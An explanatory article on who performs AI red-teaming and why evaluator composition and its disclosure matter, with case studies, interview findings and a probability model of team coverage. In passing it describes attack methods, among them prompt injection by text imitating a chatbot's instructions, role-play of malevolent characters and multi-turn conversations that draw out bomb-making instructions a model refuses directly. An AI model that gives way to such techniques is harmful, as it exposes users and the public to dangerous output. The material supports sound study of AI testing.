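# Diversity and disclosure of evaluator composition in AI red-teaming

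## What a red team is and who is on it

In red-teaming, people or programs test an artificial intelligence (AI) system by trying to make it fail. They use questions and tasks to draw out harmful or unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for a weapon, abusing an ethnic group or revealing somebody's private address. The developer can then fix the fault before the public encounters it, or at least learn how serious it is.

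*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the United States military in the 1960s had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" that represented its own side. Computer security specialists later adopted the term. To red-team a language model, a tester usually types a prompt, reads the answer and adapts the next prompt to it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) calls this interactive prompting.

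A chatbot's failure is usually a piece of text, and somebody has to judge whether it is harmful, to whom, and how badly, whereas an intruder either gets into a computer network or does not. After 26 interviews and visits to three public red-teaming events, Singh and colleagues listed who gets to define problematic behaviour and who should take part among the field's open questions. An evaluator is any person or AI model whose choices shape a red-team finding, and the composition of a red team is the makeup of its evaluators.

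### From commission to report

A hypothetical company has built a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and wants to test it before a pharmacy chain puts it on its website.

The commissioner is the person or body that sets the scope of the test and chooses the other evaluators. Here it is the company itself, which decides which version of the chatbot to test (with or without its safety filters), which harms to look for, and how much time and money to spend. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, makes much the same decisions. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's internal teams generally set the first priorities because they know the model best, and outside testers then refine or broaden those priorities.

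Attackers then interact with the system and try to make it fail. Within the scope, they decide what to try, how long to persist with one line of questioning and what to write up. For example, a nurse might pose as a worried parent, or a security researcher might paste in text that imitates the company's instructions to the chatbot.

The rater reads the exchange and judges whether the output counts as a failure and how serious it is. If two raters disagree, or an attacker contests a rating, an arbitrator decides. For example, a senior pharmacist might rule that a dose one rater marked as dangerous is normal for the patient's condition. The findings then go back to the commissioner, who decides which faults to repair, which to publish and what to tell the pharmacies about safety.

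In real tests, one body often holds several of these roles. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran a public contest in attacking AI agents. The institute helped fund the contest and calibrate the automated judging, and its staff decided the appeals, so it was both part commissioner and sole arbitrator. The AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed some of the prize money. After a round of testing at OpenAI, the company's own teams determine whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if none applies, whether to write a new one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable.

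### Validity and coverage

Two standards for judging the result of a red-team test are validity and coverage. Validity is how well a finding supports the safety claim that people draw from it. Coverage is the share of a system's failures, or kinds of failure, that the test would find.

Suppose that the pharmacy chatbot has ten kinds of failure. Twelve testers, all English-speaking software engineers, spend a week on it and find two. In one, a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, and the chatbot treats the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. The testers word the question twenty ways and get the wrong dose nineteen times, and a pharmacist confirms the error. The finding is valid, and it strongly supports the claim that the chatbot endangers children whose parents give their weight in pounds. But the test's coverage is only two in ten. The testers missed the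 other eight kinds of failure, which include confusing brand names in Spanish and answering hints of suicide with a dosage table. If the company fixes the two known faults and announces that the chatbot is safe, the test's valid findings provide almost no support for that announcement.

A red team can also have good coverage but poor validity. A large and varied team may cover all ten kinds of failure, while its raters, who know no pharmacology, mark harmless answers as dangerous and miss dangerous ones.

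Outside invented examples, nobody knows the full list of failures, so nobody can state coverage as a fraction. Evaluators can still compare tests and notice gaps. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic did so with their own data in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and found two gaps because people other than the original attackers looked. Their models had been trained partly on Python code, yet they saw no requests for harmful code among 38,961 attacks. Staff who tried the models informally also found a type of attack missing from the dataset, in which the tester asks the model to play a malevolent character.

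### Five dimensions of composition

Five groups of differences among evaluators come up often in discussions of red-teaming. Demographic background includes characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity, disability and education. Language and region are separate because a team that is demographically balanced for one country may still fail to recognize an insult from another. Singapore's media regulator focused on language and region in a challenge it ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. Over 350 participants from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and in regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

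Expertise includes knowledge of a subject, such as chemistry or law, and skill in attacking software. It affects the validity of a red team's findings as much as their coverage. Ganguli and colleagues admit that they did not know how to assess answers to a request for bomb-making instructions, because they could not tell whether the raters knew anything about explosives.

Affiliation and funding concern who employs an evaluator, who pays for the work and what else the evaluator stands to gain. Ahmad and colleagues note that outside testers often have research interests or other stakes of their own, and that early access to a model can give them an advantage in research or business. Gray Swan (2026) carries out private evaluations for AI companies that are its customers, and it also publishes evaluations of their models. It pays for the published evaluations itself and has a public conflict-of-interest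 policy.

The last dimension is convictions, which organisers record least readily. It covers any belief that could sway an evaluator's judgement, such as views on free speech, drugs, religion or how dangerous AI is in general. How much these beliefs can affect a judgement depends on the risk. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by whether people would dispute the definition of the risk under study, as with hate speech, or agree on it, as with leaks of private information. They found that 69 papers studied only disputable risks and another 14 studied both kinds. They acknowledge that the line between the two is blurred, but by their count most of this research deals with outputs that two competent raters could judge differently because they hold different values.

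Every evaluator has a place on all five dimensions at once, and a team can be varied on one and uniform on another.

### Who has done the work

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowdworkers and ordinary users among the people who have attacked AI systems. Non-disclosure agreements often hide the details. Three unusually well-documented efforts from 2022 to 2024 show how much organisers' approaches have differed.

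For an early red team at Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 17 through the freelance platform Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Anthropic asked the crowdworkers to make the assistant behave badly, on any topic, and did not define harm. They picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn and scored their own success from 0 to 4 at the end, so they were raters as well as attackers. Three reviewers later rescored a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among the attacker and the reviewers was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

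Of the 324 workers, 115 filled in a demographic survey, and there is no demographic record of the other 209. Ninety-four respondents described themselves as white, ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic. No respondent was under 25. Seventy-four had at least a college degree, a share about twice that in the American population.

The survey is an even weaker guide to the attacks themselves, because some 50 people made about 80% of them, roughly 600 each, against fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Since the survey was anonymous, Anthropic could not connect anybody's background with the attacks they made, so the table describing the red team may hardly describe the people who produced most of its findings. Because workers were paid by the task, some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues found that the busiest workers had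 not distorted the main comparison between models, but that check does not show what a more evenly shared effort would have turned up.

In August 2023, the organisers of a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to involve a wider range of people. According to their press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), 2,244 people attacked models from eight developers in 17,469 conversations. Each participant had 50 minutes. SeedAI, a nonprofit and one of the organisers, flew in 220 students from 18 states, according to the slides *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. Black Tech Street, a group from Tulsa, brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of the city's Greenwood district.

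There were therefore far more attackers than Anthropic had, and the organisers had sought out people whom such events usually miss. But the attackers worked through 21 preset challenges, such as getting a model to do bad arithmetic or invent a place, rather than choosing what to look for, and a panel of judges awarded the points. Humane Intelligence led the design of the challenges "in equal partnership" with the model companies, the White House and civil society organisations, so the companies being tested shared the commissioner's role. The report's summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* discloses that employees of Cohere and Google, two of the eight developers, co-wrote the later findings and that all the partners saw the text in advance. The authors describe their analysis as independent.

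The White House said the event confirmed that groups with different backgrounds and expertise must keep testing these systems. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) made this claim while the organisers were still analysing the results, so the claim can hardly rest on a comparison of what different groups found.

OpenAI instead selected its testers. Its testing began in-house and expanded to include outside specialists, whom it sought partly through an open call, OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network*. By 2024 its stated method was to identify which threats mattered for a model, then choose testers to match. For GPT-4, a language model, it prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it looked more for experience with misinformation and biased representation. Ahmad and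 colleagues write that the ideal team may vary by professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages spoken. These examples cover three of the five dimensions. Elsewhere they say that worldviews should be diverse, but they do not explain how to select for this. They also describe independence as a benefit of using outsiders, although OpenAI chooses the outsiders who test its products.

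Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, including Anthropic's and the one at DEF CON, alongside the 104 papers. They found teams of handpicked experts, teams drawn from crowds and teams made up of language models, and concluded that there was "no consensus on who should perform red-teaming". Crowds with little time went for the risks where they could succeed easily. Experts went deeper, but the people who selected them could introduce bias. Some researchers called for more diversity as a remedy, while others warned that the term was usually left undefined. Feffer and colleagues suggest defining it separately for each risk, so that a test for failures in rarely supported languages, for example, calls for speakers of those languages. Georgetown University researchers returned to DEF CON the following summer to see whether a consensus was forming, but they still had questions about how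 to do red-teaming, as they report in CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024).

Red-teaming has since come to involve more kinds of evaluator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran most of the evaluations of its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models in-house. Anthropic also uses crowdworkers for adversarial testing, and outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR. For a model released in July 2026, OpenAI used expert staff, external testers and more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*. The UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular test OpenAI's models from outside, and Gray Swan can call on a community of more than 23,000 attackers. Developers still decide which outsiders can test a model before its release. The UK institute had been able to test Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic withheld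 Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

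## How the choice of people decides what is tested

Whoever commissions a red team has to guess how a system might do harm before anyone has attacked it. According to Georgetown's CSET (2025), a company's predictions about its model's effects on the world influence who joins the red team, which scenarios they test and what the developers do with the results. If the predictions are wrong, the red team has blind spots, or its members' expertise does not fit the goals of the exercise.

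Suppose the company with the pharmacy chatbot expects wrong doses and leaked patient records, so it hires pharmacists and security engineers. The pharmacists ask about doses and drug interactions, and the engineers try to extract records. Nobody on the team has worked with suicidal patients or buys medicines under Spanish brand names, so nobody tests how the chatbot responds to suicidal users or to those names, and the final report has no findings on either. A reader may conclude that the chatbot handles both well. The company may think so too, and plan its next test around the faults it already knows about.

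A commissioner can try to avoid this by leaving the instructions open, as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers. Practitioners interviewed by Singh and colleagues saw merit in both open instructions and lists of known risks. One valued a list because it tells testers what to check, but said that even testers who are free to go beyond it "often lean back on that list". Another objected that telling crowdworkers what counts as harmful erases their own values, which defeats the purpose of recruiting people with different views.

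### Inside organisations

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. The first two interviews helped refine the questions, and the other 15 made up the formal study. Only two of the 17 participants were women, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

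Few of the interviewees drew on research about users when deciding which harms to look for. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and inconsistent answers, ranging from gullible people and teenagers to only the customers of the company's shopping platform.

Often the employer had already decided what to test. One participant worked at a social media company whose AI system writes comments beneath users' posts. He and three colleagues each had a set of keywords to monitor, and they kept their discussions to those keywords. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce them. Such a test can provide valid evidence that a chatbot avoids banned words, but it covers almost none of the harm a chatbot can do with ordinary words.

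Working closely with developers can also narrow what red-teamers test. One participant thought that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults in that training, and so run into the defences their colleagues have prepared. Eleven participants said that red-teaming began only after the software had been built, when a serious finding is expensive to act on. One participant's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, and another participant's managers ordered the attacks to stop.

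Managers also assigned people to test for particular harms for reasons unrelated to their skill at finding those harms. At one company, men who disliked testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other tasks or left. Managers thought women were less likely to quit, and gradually gave all of this work to women.

Ren and colleagues found their participants through social networks and referrals, so the interviews cannot show how common these practices are. Long lists of government-compiled terms may also be more typical of China than of other countries.

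Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, expect similar blind spots at American companies. "Sociotechnical" means that the results depend on people and institutions as well as on the technology. They compare red-teaming with the early moderation of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge content. These employees found some harms obvious but often underestimated the harms faced by women, marginalized ethnic groups and people with stigmatized sexual or gender identities. Gillespie and colleagues note that the 50-odd experts who helped OpenAI test GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

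The paper is an essay by Microsoft researchers with no new data on red teams. It gives a reason to expect company staff to miss some harms, but it cannot show which ones they have missed. As the paper points out, outside researchers have little opportunity to study commercial red teams.

### Training and inherited lists

Many red-teamers use published datasets of attacks that other people wrote, so the datasets' creators influence the test without being on the team. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues invited 76 people who had built or used such datasets and interviewed the 22 who accepted. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. The interviewees worked in eight countries. All had a background in computer science, and fifteen were doctoral students.

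Twenty of them saw red-teaming as exploration. In their view, there are far too many possible prompts to try, so the task is to search efficiently for varied attacks that work. They judged a method largely by its success rate and how much of the space of possible prompts it covered. The other two saw red-teaming as classification. They started with a defined fault, such as hate speech or self-contradiction, and used labelled examples to measure how accurately they could detect it. Because classification defines failure in advance, it is less likely than exploration to find an unexpected kind.

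Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this difference to training. They say the explorers were trained in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and the other two in language processing. Their description of the sample makes this doubtful. Fourteen participants named language models or language processing as their expertise, and only four named machine learning or reinforcement learning, so at least twelve people with a language background must have taken the exploratory view.

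There is better evidence for how the participants' similarities affected their testing. None of the 22 had red-teamed with experts from outside computer science, although one said that it takes a professional to judge instructions for making poison gas. Nineteen tested only single prompts. One of the other three had found that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but provide them over a longer conversation that hides its purpose. Another participant, who was working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in his home country.

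Participants who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. One took prompts from AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful instructions, and favoured illegal acts over fake news about celebrities because he thought them more serious. Another considered his dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list of risks, but that check would miss any risk not on the list. Participants who built new datasets also had to choose what to include. One team working on stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. If other teams reuse a dataset like this, a harm that its creators left out can go untested for years.

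### Countries that supply data but do not run tests

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) mapped the evaluations that developers and outsiders carry out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), they found that the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, was consistently underrepresented, both among evaluators and among the people and places that evaluation frameworks consider.

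Adan and colleagues ask how much control evaluators have once they are included. Their framework distinguishes authority over design (deciding what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs). They applied it to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes.

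Kenya was the network's only African member. In a multilingual exercise in early 2025, its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore ran the tests for ten languages and built the scoring tools. In an exercise on AI agents later that year, the Kenyan staff also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Of the three African projects on multilingual safety that Adan and colleagues examined, only this one introduced risks defined from African contexts. A single case cannot prove much, but here a wider choice of people changed what was tested.

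The Kenyans still depended on others to run and score their tasks, and the records don't show Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. Money alone doesn't explain this, since the records don't show Canada running one either. The automated scoring in the second exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice its errors had little control over the tools. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records cannot show whether this division of labour caused the errors, or whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

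Among the African projects, those that controlled only the design were at most partially independent. The two that scored high on independence, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African one of sentiment analysis, also controlled their own infrastructure. Adan and colleagues point out that this result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Equipment was not always the obstacle, since a fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona needed only one consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and their staff were credited as co-authors for collecting images but did not design the evaluation or analyse the results.

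### Catastrophic and everyday harms

Commissioners look for evaluators who know about the risks they fear, such as biologists for an engineered pandemic, or employment lawyers and job applicants for unfair hiring. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that current plans for outside evaluation focus too much on risks like engineered pandemics. Independent verification organisations would be licensed to check whether AI systems meet set criteria, and several American states have begun to legislate for them.

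Kalkar and colleagues begin with the power that leading developers already have over what gets assessed, who assesses it and what becomes public. Most of the proposals focus on these companies' models and on catastrophic risk. A draft bill that Anthropic floated, for example, would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. Kalkar and colleagues say this focus puts "a developer-defined evaluation agenda" ahead of more common harms that already occur. If money and training follow the same agenda, evaluators will become good at answering developers' questions but be of little help to an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants.

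Those who favour focusing on catastrophe argue first that it would be so severe that even a small chance of it can outweigh many lesser harms. In 2023, many industry leaders and academics signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

An AI governance expert interviewed by Singh and colleagues explained that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, people will copy them and the developer can no longer remove a dangerous ability. Such a model therefore has to be tested before release. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can still intervene after release.

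Far fewer people can tell whether instructions for a nerve agent would work than can recognize an insult to their own community. Anthropic has said that red-teaming by the general public tends to find broad types of harm and does not produce clear accounts of how a high-risk threat would unfold. If only a few people can do the most specialized tests, there is a case for reserving their time for those tests.

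These arguments justify giving catastrophic risks their own tests and experts, but a model that passes such tests may still treat job applicants unfairly. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a harm's severity and reversibility should help decide which systems need an independent check. The disagreement is over whether catastrophe should be the default focus and whether it crowds out other work. Kalkar and colleagues cite Reuel and colleagues' finding that developers report little about matters such as labour practices and environmental costs. This finding is evidence of neglect, but it does not show that work on catastrophic risks caused the neglect.

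Developers are not alone in deciding which catastrophic risks are tested. According to CSET, national security concerns drove earlier tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Kalkar and colleagues also have interests in what is tested. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also belong to Humane Intelligence, which organises public red-teaming and could gain work if evaluations covered more kinds of harm.

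### Opening the tests to the public

Public red-teaming is one proposed remedy for the narrowness of company teams. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three programmes that Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024. The first was a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), open to any adult US resident. It enrolled 457 people, who attacked three language models online. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser produce errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

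The second programme took place at a security conference that October, with testers selected from the pilot's 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues say this produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds, but give no breakdown. Choosing the top scorers favours people who are good at the tasks the organisers set, and may leave out someone who noticed a different kind of problem. The third programme was the Singapore challenge on stereotypes.

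People from outside the industry ask questions that a company would be unlikely to plan for. Singh and colleagues met a student at DEF CON who asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. At an event in Tulsa, another participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies beneath a reservoir, and the model could not answer. It is debatable whether such gaps amount to harm. One AI governance expert complained to Singh and colleagues that organisers recruit people "off the street" with no training in testing, and asked why anyone should trust their results.

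Letting the public take part in red-teaming does not by itself give them a say in what is tested. NIST chose the pilot's three scenarios, and Singh and colleagues observe that public events generally let people test finished systems but give them no influence over systems still in development. Gillespie and colleagues add that asking marginalized people to explain their own marginalization can easily become transactional. The conference exercise went a step further than having testers attack the software. Its organisers gave them six categories of risk based on NIST's guidance and also asked them to judge how useful that guidance was.

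## When a mixed team finds more failures

A team of testers with different backgrounds can look for more kinds of failure than a uniform one, but a company that hires for variety may have to pass over better testers. A simple probability model shows when this tradeoff is worth making.

### The coverage of a team

Suppose that a system has m failures, numbered j = 1 to m, and that evaluator i has a probability pᵢⱼ of finding failure j. The evaluator then misses that failure with probability 1 − pᵢⱼ. If the evaluators search independently, so that one person's success does not change anybody else's chances, the probability that they all miss it is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. Subtracting this product from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them finds the failure. The average over all failures is the team's expected coverage:

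expected coverage = (1/m) × Σⱼ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)]

Here Σⱼ means adding up over the failures, and Πᵢ means multiplying over the evaluators.

In this version of the pharmacy chatbot example, half the failures are wrong doses (type A) and half are bad answers to people in distress (type B). A pharmacist (X) has a 0.4 chance of finding any given type A failure and a 0.05 chance of finding any given type B one. For a crisis counsellor (Y), these chances are reversed. The company can afford four testers.

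All four members of a team of pharmacists miss a wrong dose with probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. They all miss a bad answer to someone in distress with probability 0.95⁴, or 0.81. The team therefore finds most type A failures but few type B failures, for a total of 52.8%. In a team of two pharmacists and two counsellors, two members are fairly likely to find any given failure and two are not. All four miss it with probability 0.6² × 0.95², or 0.32, so the team finds 67.5% of failures. The mixed team has no advantage in average ability, since a pharmacist and a counsellor each find 22.5% of failures when working alone.

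| Team | Type A found | Type B found | All failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pharmacists | 87.0% | 18.5% | 52.8% |
| Three pharmacists, one counsellor | 79.5% | 48.6% | 64.0% |
| Two pharmacists, two counsellors | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Two pharmacists, two weak counsellors | 65.4% | 26.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the first counsellor, who adds about 11 percentage points. The second adds less than 4.

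In the last row, the only available counsellors are poor testers, with a 0.10 chance of finding a type B failure and a 0.02 chance of finding a type A one. The mixed team then covers less than the four pharmacists. It still finds more type B failures, but this gain is smaller than its loss on wrong doses. The company should prefer the mixed team only if a bad answer to someone in distress matters at least 2.6 times as much as a wrong dose.

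Still, the counsellors do not have to be as good as the pharmacists. If each counsellor finds 2% of type A failures and 19% of type B, the mixed team finds as many failures as the four pharmacists. Working alone, such a counsellor finds about 10% of all failures, less than half as many as a pharmacist.

### How much a clean report proves

Suppose the four pharmacists report no type B failures. Since a given type B failure would escape them 81% of the time, their clean report is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If the company had thought there was a 50% chance that the chatbot answers a certain hint of suicide with a dosage table, the report should lower its estimate only to 45%. A clean report on a particular wrong dose should lower the estimate from 50% to 11%. A clean report from two pharmacists and two good counsellors would lower either estimate to about 25%.

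Hiring more testers of the same kind is a slow way to fix this. A 90% chance of finding a given type B failure would take 45 pharmacists but only five counsellors. If a company reports that 45 people tested its chatbot, readers therefore learn little about whether the testing would find type B failures unless the company also reports who the testers were.

### Why independent testers miss the same things

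Software engineers worked out much of this theory in the 1980s for a different purpose. In some aircraft and railway systems, separate teams write two or more versions of the same program so that one can make up for another's errors. Early practitioners tended to assume that versions would fail independently if the teams did not communicate.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation in 1985: some inputs are hard for everyone, so a failure by one team's program suggests that the other team's will fail too.

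The same reasoning applies to two evaluators if missing a failure takes the place of a program's error. Pick one of the system's failures at random, and let q₁ and q₂ be the two evaluators' chances of missing it. Then:

chance that both miss it = (average of q₁) × (average of q₂) + covariance of q₁ and q₂

The covariance is positive if the two evaluators tend to have trouble with the same failures, and negative if the failures that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other. In the example, every good tester misses 77.5% of failures on average, so two with zero covariance would both miss a failure with probability 0.775 × 0.775, or 0.601. Two pharmacists have a covariance of +0.031, which raises the probability to 0.631. A pharmacist and a counsellor have a covariance of −0.031, which lowers it to 0.570. Keeping two pharmacists in separate rooms would not reduce their overlap, because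 it comes from what pharmacists find difficult, not from what they say to each other.

Eckhardt and Lee's model had only one way of developing programs, which corresponds to a team of pharmacists. The covariance is then a variance, which can never be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for different methods of development, so the covariance could be negative. They also proved that, other things being equal, it is best to use all the available methods and spread the versions across them as evenly as possible. With five versions and methods A, B and C, for instance, AABBC is better than AAABC.

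Their proof covers systems that fail only if every version fails. Attackers on a red team fit that description because a failure stays hidden only if all of them miss it. The proof doesn't cover raters who decide by majority vote, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that three versions built by different methods can do worse in a majority vote than three built by the same method. The theorem therefore supports using varied attackers but leaves open whether a panel of raters should be varied.

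"Other things being equal" means that the methods are equally reliable on average. If method B differs from A but is much less reliable, an A program and a B program can fail together more often than two A programs, as with the weak counsellors. But two methods that are each less reliable than A or B can still make the best pair if their errors overlap less.

These results are averages, and a particular team may do better or worse. Knight and Leveson grouped their program versions in threes and let the majority decide each output. On average, the groups were about ten times as reliable as single versions, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

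Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure how far errors overlap rather than assume it. A red team would therefore need to record everyone who finds each failure, including those who find it after someone else has reported it. Even then, the record would not include failures that nobody finds.

Independence also has a drawback. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 aircraft because they would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Red-team organisers face a similar choice. Attackers who swap tips early may all try the same trick, but a pharmacist who notices an odd reply about overdoses cannot tell a counsellor about it if they are not allowed to talk. AI models used as attackers may miss the same failures even if they never communicate.

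### When a few people do most of the work

The coverage formula counts each member of the team as one search, but some people do far more testing than others. One way to allow for this is to calculate an effective number of evaluators. If sᵢ is evaluator i's share of the attacks, then:

effective number = 1 / Σᵢ sᵢ²

Ecologists use the same formula to count species, and political scientists use it to count parties. Four people who make equal numbers of attacks have an effective number of four. If two of them make 45% of the attacks each and the other two make 5% each, the effective number is 2.4. The 324 crowdworkers that Ganguli and colleagues recruited have an effective number of at most 77, because roughly 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks.

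Unequal work can undo the benefit of a mixed team. Suppose the two busy people are the pharmacists and the two who do little are the good counsellors. If doubling a person's testing has the same effect as adding a second tester of the same kind, the team's coverage falls from 67.5% to 58.3%, although the total work is unchanged.

The effective number measures how evenly people share the work, but not how much they differ. Four pharmacists who split the work equally also score four, yet they cover only 52.8%. The commissioner can apply the formula to professions, languages or countries as well as to individuals. In the team where pharmacists make 90% of the attacks, the effective number of professions is 1.2, although the list of members would show two.

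### Can diversity beat ability?

A commissioner who has ranked applicants by skill might still wonder whether to take the top ten or a more varied group. Hong and Page (2004) famously argued for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Page later called their result as certain as 1 + 1 = 2.

They began with a simulation in which simple programs search for a high value among 2,000 points on a circle, each assigned a random value between 0 and 100. Each program has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and checks the points that far ahead. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a team, each program starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no program can improve on the result.

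With steps of up to 12 places, teams of the ten best programs reached an average value of 92.56, while teams of ten random programs reached 94.53. The best programs tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. In teams of 20, where the best programs were a little more varied, the gap shrank from about 2 points to 0.9.

Hong and Page then proved a theorem about problem solvers who never exchange a solution for a worse one. It has three conditions:

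- No solver can find the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver in the population can make progress.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there is a team size at which a randomly drawn team beats an equally large team of the best individuals from a larger randomly drawn group.

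In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that the corrected theorem is trivial, and illustrated this with a population of six kinds of solver. A group of 50 drawn at random, with repeats allowed, will almost certainly include all six kinds, and by the second condition such a group always finds the best solution. If 10,000 are drawn instead and the best 50 kept, those 50 will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, who by the first condition sometimes fails. The random group wins because the other group consists of identical solvers, and employers don't have to choose from identical candidates.

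Thompson also reproduced the simulation and got the same result, but she disputed the explanation. She argued that if diversity made the random teams better, teams chosen for maximum diversity should do better still, but in her runs they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She credited randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve search methods.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) replies that her mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, but it accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. Daniel Singer defended the original explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that the dispute depends on how one measures diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication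 and takes a middle position, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when.

Thompson's objection to the theorem is hard to answer in red-teaming. The theorem's second condition effectively requires that, for every failure, someone in the applicant pool could find it. A commissioner cannot know whether this is true, and it probably isn't if all the applicants are English-speaking engineers. A random draw from that pool would not include anyone who knows the Spanish brand names.

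Choosing programs at random also sacrificed very little ability in the simulation. In the one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best program scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The weak counsellors, however, find 6% of failures alone, while a pharmacist finds 22.5%. The coverage formula is a better guide for a commissioner than the theorem because it shows both the loss of ability and the reduction in overlap.

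Hong and Page's result also concerns functional diversity, which is differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. They distinguish this from identity diversity, which is differences in characteristics such as ethnicity, age or gender. A pharmacist from Lagos and one from Leeds, for example, may ask the chatbot the same questions despite their different backgrounds. Hong and Page think identity plausibly affects how people search, but their model does not show this.

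Raters have a different task again, since they mostly answer yes-or-no questions. Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* notes that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off between diversity and expertise for small groups that discuss such questions.

### Evidence from usability tests and work teams

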